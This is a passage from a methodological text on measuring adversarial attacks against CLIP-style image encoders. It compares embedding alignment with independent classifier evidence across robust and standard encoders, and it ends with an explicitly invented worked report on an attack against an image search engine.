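Evidence at one level does not imply evidence at the next. Yang and Zhou tested how well L1 predicts L2, using a ResNet-50 as an independent check. The ResNet-50 had learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes from labels, while most of the attacked encoders were vision transformers trained on images and text.

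If g_c is the judge's raw score for class c, the margin of the target class a is

m_a = g_a − ln( average of exp(g_c) over all other classes c )

An attack might raise this margin merely by making the judge less sure of the original class, which would help every other class too. Yang and Zhou therefore also computed the change in margin for 16 randomly chosen classes, using the same attacked picture, and subtracted the average:

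evidence = change in m_a − average change in m for the 16 random classes

If the target's margin rises by 4 and the random classes' margins rise by 1 on average, the evidence score is 3.

They also needed to show that the judge could recognise a target that was really there. They blended each picture with a real photograph of the target class in proportions of 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent, and the average score rose with every step. The 50 per cent blend scored 5.37, which they set as the reference level before the main experiments. The same blend scored 5.71 on held-out pictures and 4.65 in a later replication, so the reference is uncertain by about 15 per cent. It is also a demanding standard for an attack that should be invisible, because a 50 per cent blend looks like a double exposure.

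### Alignment and recognition in six encoders

Yang and Zhou attacked CLIP, SigLIP and four versions of CLIP fine-tuned on attacked images for robustness (FARE, TeCoA, PMG and TRADES). They used 20 steps of the Adam optimiser to raise each image's cosine similarity with the target text and lower its similarity with the original class.

The first study covered CLIP, FARE and TeCoA, with 300 attacked images for each encoder and budget. At a budget of 64/255, ordinary CLIP had the highest alignment with the target (0.49) but an evidence score of only 0.79. TeCoA had an alignment of 0.32 and an evidence score of 5.24, just below the reference of 5.37.

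The second study tested all six encoders:

| Encoder | Evidence at 4/255 | Evidence at 16/255 | Evidence at 64/255 | Alignment at 64/255 | Target in judge's top five at 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 2% |
| FARE | 0.33 | 2.31 | 3.29 | 0.38 | 18% |
| TeCoA | 0.28 | 2.97 | 4.98 | 0.32 | 27% |
| PMG | 0.39 | 3.07 | 4.90 | 0.32 | 26% |
| TRADES | 0.37 | 2.87 | 4.30 | 0.32 | 21% |
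| SigLIP | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 1% |

At 16/255 and 64/255, attacks on the robustly fine-tuned encoders produced far more independent evidence than attacks on CLIP did. All eight planned comparisons between the two were statistically significant. This may be because robust encoders respond to features that other networks also use, so an attacker has to add something more like the target. Yang and Zhou consider their results consistent with this explanation but did not test it.

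No average reached the reference level of 5.37. The results for TeCoA in both studies and for PMG at 64/255 would pass if the reference were 4.65, so Yang and Zhou call them inconclusive. Scores also varied widely between pictures. In the first study, TeCoA's scores at 64/255 had a standard deviation of 4.4, so many pictures almost certainly exceeded the reference.

Any claim that a change is imperceptible depends on the budget. The attacks came close to the reference only at 64/255, which guarantees a minimum PSNR of just 12.0 decibels and so allows plainly visible changes. At 4/255, where the guaranteed minimum is 36.1 decibels, the highest average score was 0.39, or about 7 per cent of the reference.

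A better optimiser might have produced more evidence. With a learning rate of 0.01, Adam can move a colour value by only about 51/255 in 20 steps, if values run from 0 to 1, so the attack probably couldn't use the whole budget of 64/255. But Yang and Zhou also ran two standard attacks for 100 steps on separate pictures, and neither reached the reference. Against CLIP at 64/255, PGD raised the alignment from 0.49 to 0.63, while the evidence score fell from 0.75 to 0.61. The original attack had the highest evidence score in five of the six combinations of encoder and budget, all except TeCoA at 16/255.

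### Comparing pictures and comparing encoders

Alignment can still be informative within one encoder. Yang and Zhou correlated the gain in alignment with the evidence score, picture by picture:

| Encoder | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| FARE | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| TeCoA | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

For FARE and TeCoA, pictures with a larger gain in alignment also tended to give the judge more evidence of the target, but for ordinary CLIP the two were almost unrelated.

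In the first study, the encoder with the higher average alignment always had the lower average evidence. Before running the second study, Yang and Zhou predicted that this reverse ordering would hold across all six encoders, but the rank correlation was +0.03 because SigLIP had both the lowest alignment and the lowest evidence. Without SigLIP, the correlation calculated from the table is −0.7 for the five CLIP-based encoders. SigLIP was trained with a different objective, so its cosines may not be on the same scale as CLIP's. Either way, a higher cosine in one encoder than in another is not evidence of a more successful attack.

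Yang and Zhou limit their conclusions in several ways. They used one set of 100 ImageNet classes and one attack objective, and five of the six encoders derive from the same CLIP model. The fine-tuned encoders were existing models that differed in more than their robustness, so the comparison cannot establish that robust training caused the higher evidence. They could not confirm which budget FARE was trained with. With a vision transformer as a second judge, the ordering was the same at the two larger budgets, but the robust encoders showed no advantage at 4/255. The study did not test captions, search results or human viewers, so it provides no evidence at L3 or L4.

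### Does another model need to recognise the target?

An attacker who wants to deceive one image search has no reason to care how a ResNet-50 classifies the picture. A low evidence score may even help the attacker. In the ImageBind test, the separate classifier still gave 77 per cent of attacked pictures their original label, so a second system checking these pictures would usually not have flagged them.

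This objection is right about claims limited to systems that use the attacked encoder. But such a claim needs evidence of an effect on those systems, which alignment alone may not provide. Zhang and colleagues also tested an attack that could only submit pictures to ImageBind and observe the embeddings. It reached an alignment of 0.26, slightly below the natural 0.29. ImageBind assigned the target label to 98 per cent of the attacked pictures, but none of the pictures BindDiffusion generated from these embeddings had the target as their most likely label. With more attempts, the alignment rose to 0.37 and the success rate for generation to 38 per cent. The alignment needed for success therefore depended on the application.

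Yang and Zhou are right about claims that go beyond the attacked encoder. A claim that a perturbation "adds a dog" to a picture, or that other models will detect a dog, has to be checked with another model. So does a ranking of encoders by how much of the target an attack put into the picture. The attack on ordinary CLIP looks the most successful of the six when measured by alignment, but it is the second least successful by independent evidence.

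An untargeted latent attack has no target for another model to recognise. The claim is only that the attack moved the encoder's representation far, so testing it requires that encoder. A downstream effect that the attack did not optimise still provides a more independent check.

### A worked report on an invented attack

The attack below and its results are invented. A team attacks a frozen CLIP encoder that an image search engine uses to compare pictures. The attacker knows the encoder's weights but not the search engine's gallery, which contains 10,000 photographs. The team selects 200 of these photographs and perturbs each one, with a budget of 4/255, to minimise the cosine between its clean and attacked pooled vectors.

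The team chooses its scores and controls before starting. It runs PGD and APGD from the same library for 100 steps with five restarts each, includes the encoder's resizing in the optimisation, and computes all scores from saved 8-bit files. It then uses each altered picture as a search query, and the last column shows how often the search ranks the original first.

| Picture compared with the original | Mean PSNR (dB) | Mean cosine | 10th–90th percentile of cosine | Original ranked first |
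|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 75 | 33.1 | 0.97 | 0.95–0.99 | 100% |
| Light blur | 28.4 | 0.94 | 0.89–0.98 | 99% |
| Shuffled APGD perturbation | 36.6 | 0.98 | 0.96–0.99 | 100% |
| PGD | 36.7 | 0.52 | 0.33–0.71 | 41% |
| APGD | 36.6 | 0.31 | 0.12–0.58 | 9% |
| APGD, then JPEG at quality 75 | 31.5 | 0.71 | 0.50–0.88 | 68% |
| A different photograph | 9.0 | 0.45 | 0.30–0.62 | – |

The PSNR of 36.6 decibels adds little information about input distance, because the budget already guarantees at least 36.1 decibels. Blur and compression have lower PSNRs than the attack but move the representation much less.

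The latent shift for APGD is (0.69 − 0.03) / (0.55 − 0.03) ≈ 1.3, using JPEG as the harmless reference and a different photograph as the other. On average, the attack moves the representation further than replacing the photograph with another. The percentiles show that it is much less effective on some pictures.

The downstream search ranks the original first for only 9 per cent of the APGD pictures, but for all of those with shuffled perturbations. The attack did not optimise for this ranking, so the result is independent of its objective. If the team had stopped at PGD, it would have reported 41 per cent instead of 9.

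The shuffled perturbation has the same PSNR as the attack but almost no effect, so the attack's effect comes from the direction of the change. Compressing the attacked images restores many of the original search results. If the search engine compresses uploads, the team needs to repeat the attack with compression included before claiming that the attack threatens that service.

The team hasn't shown its altered images to anyone, so it reports a maximum change of 4/255 and does not call the attack imperceptible. Viewers in Laidlaw and colleagues' study noticed some perturbations of this size.
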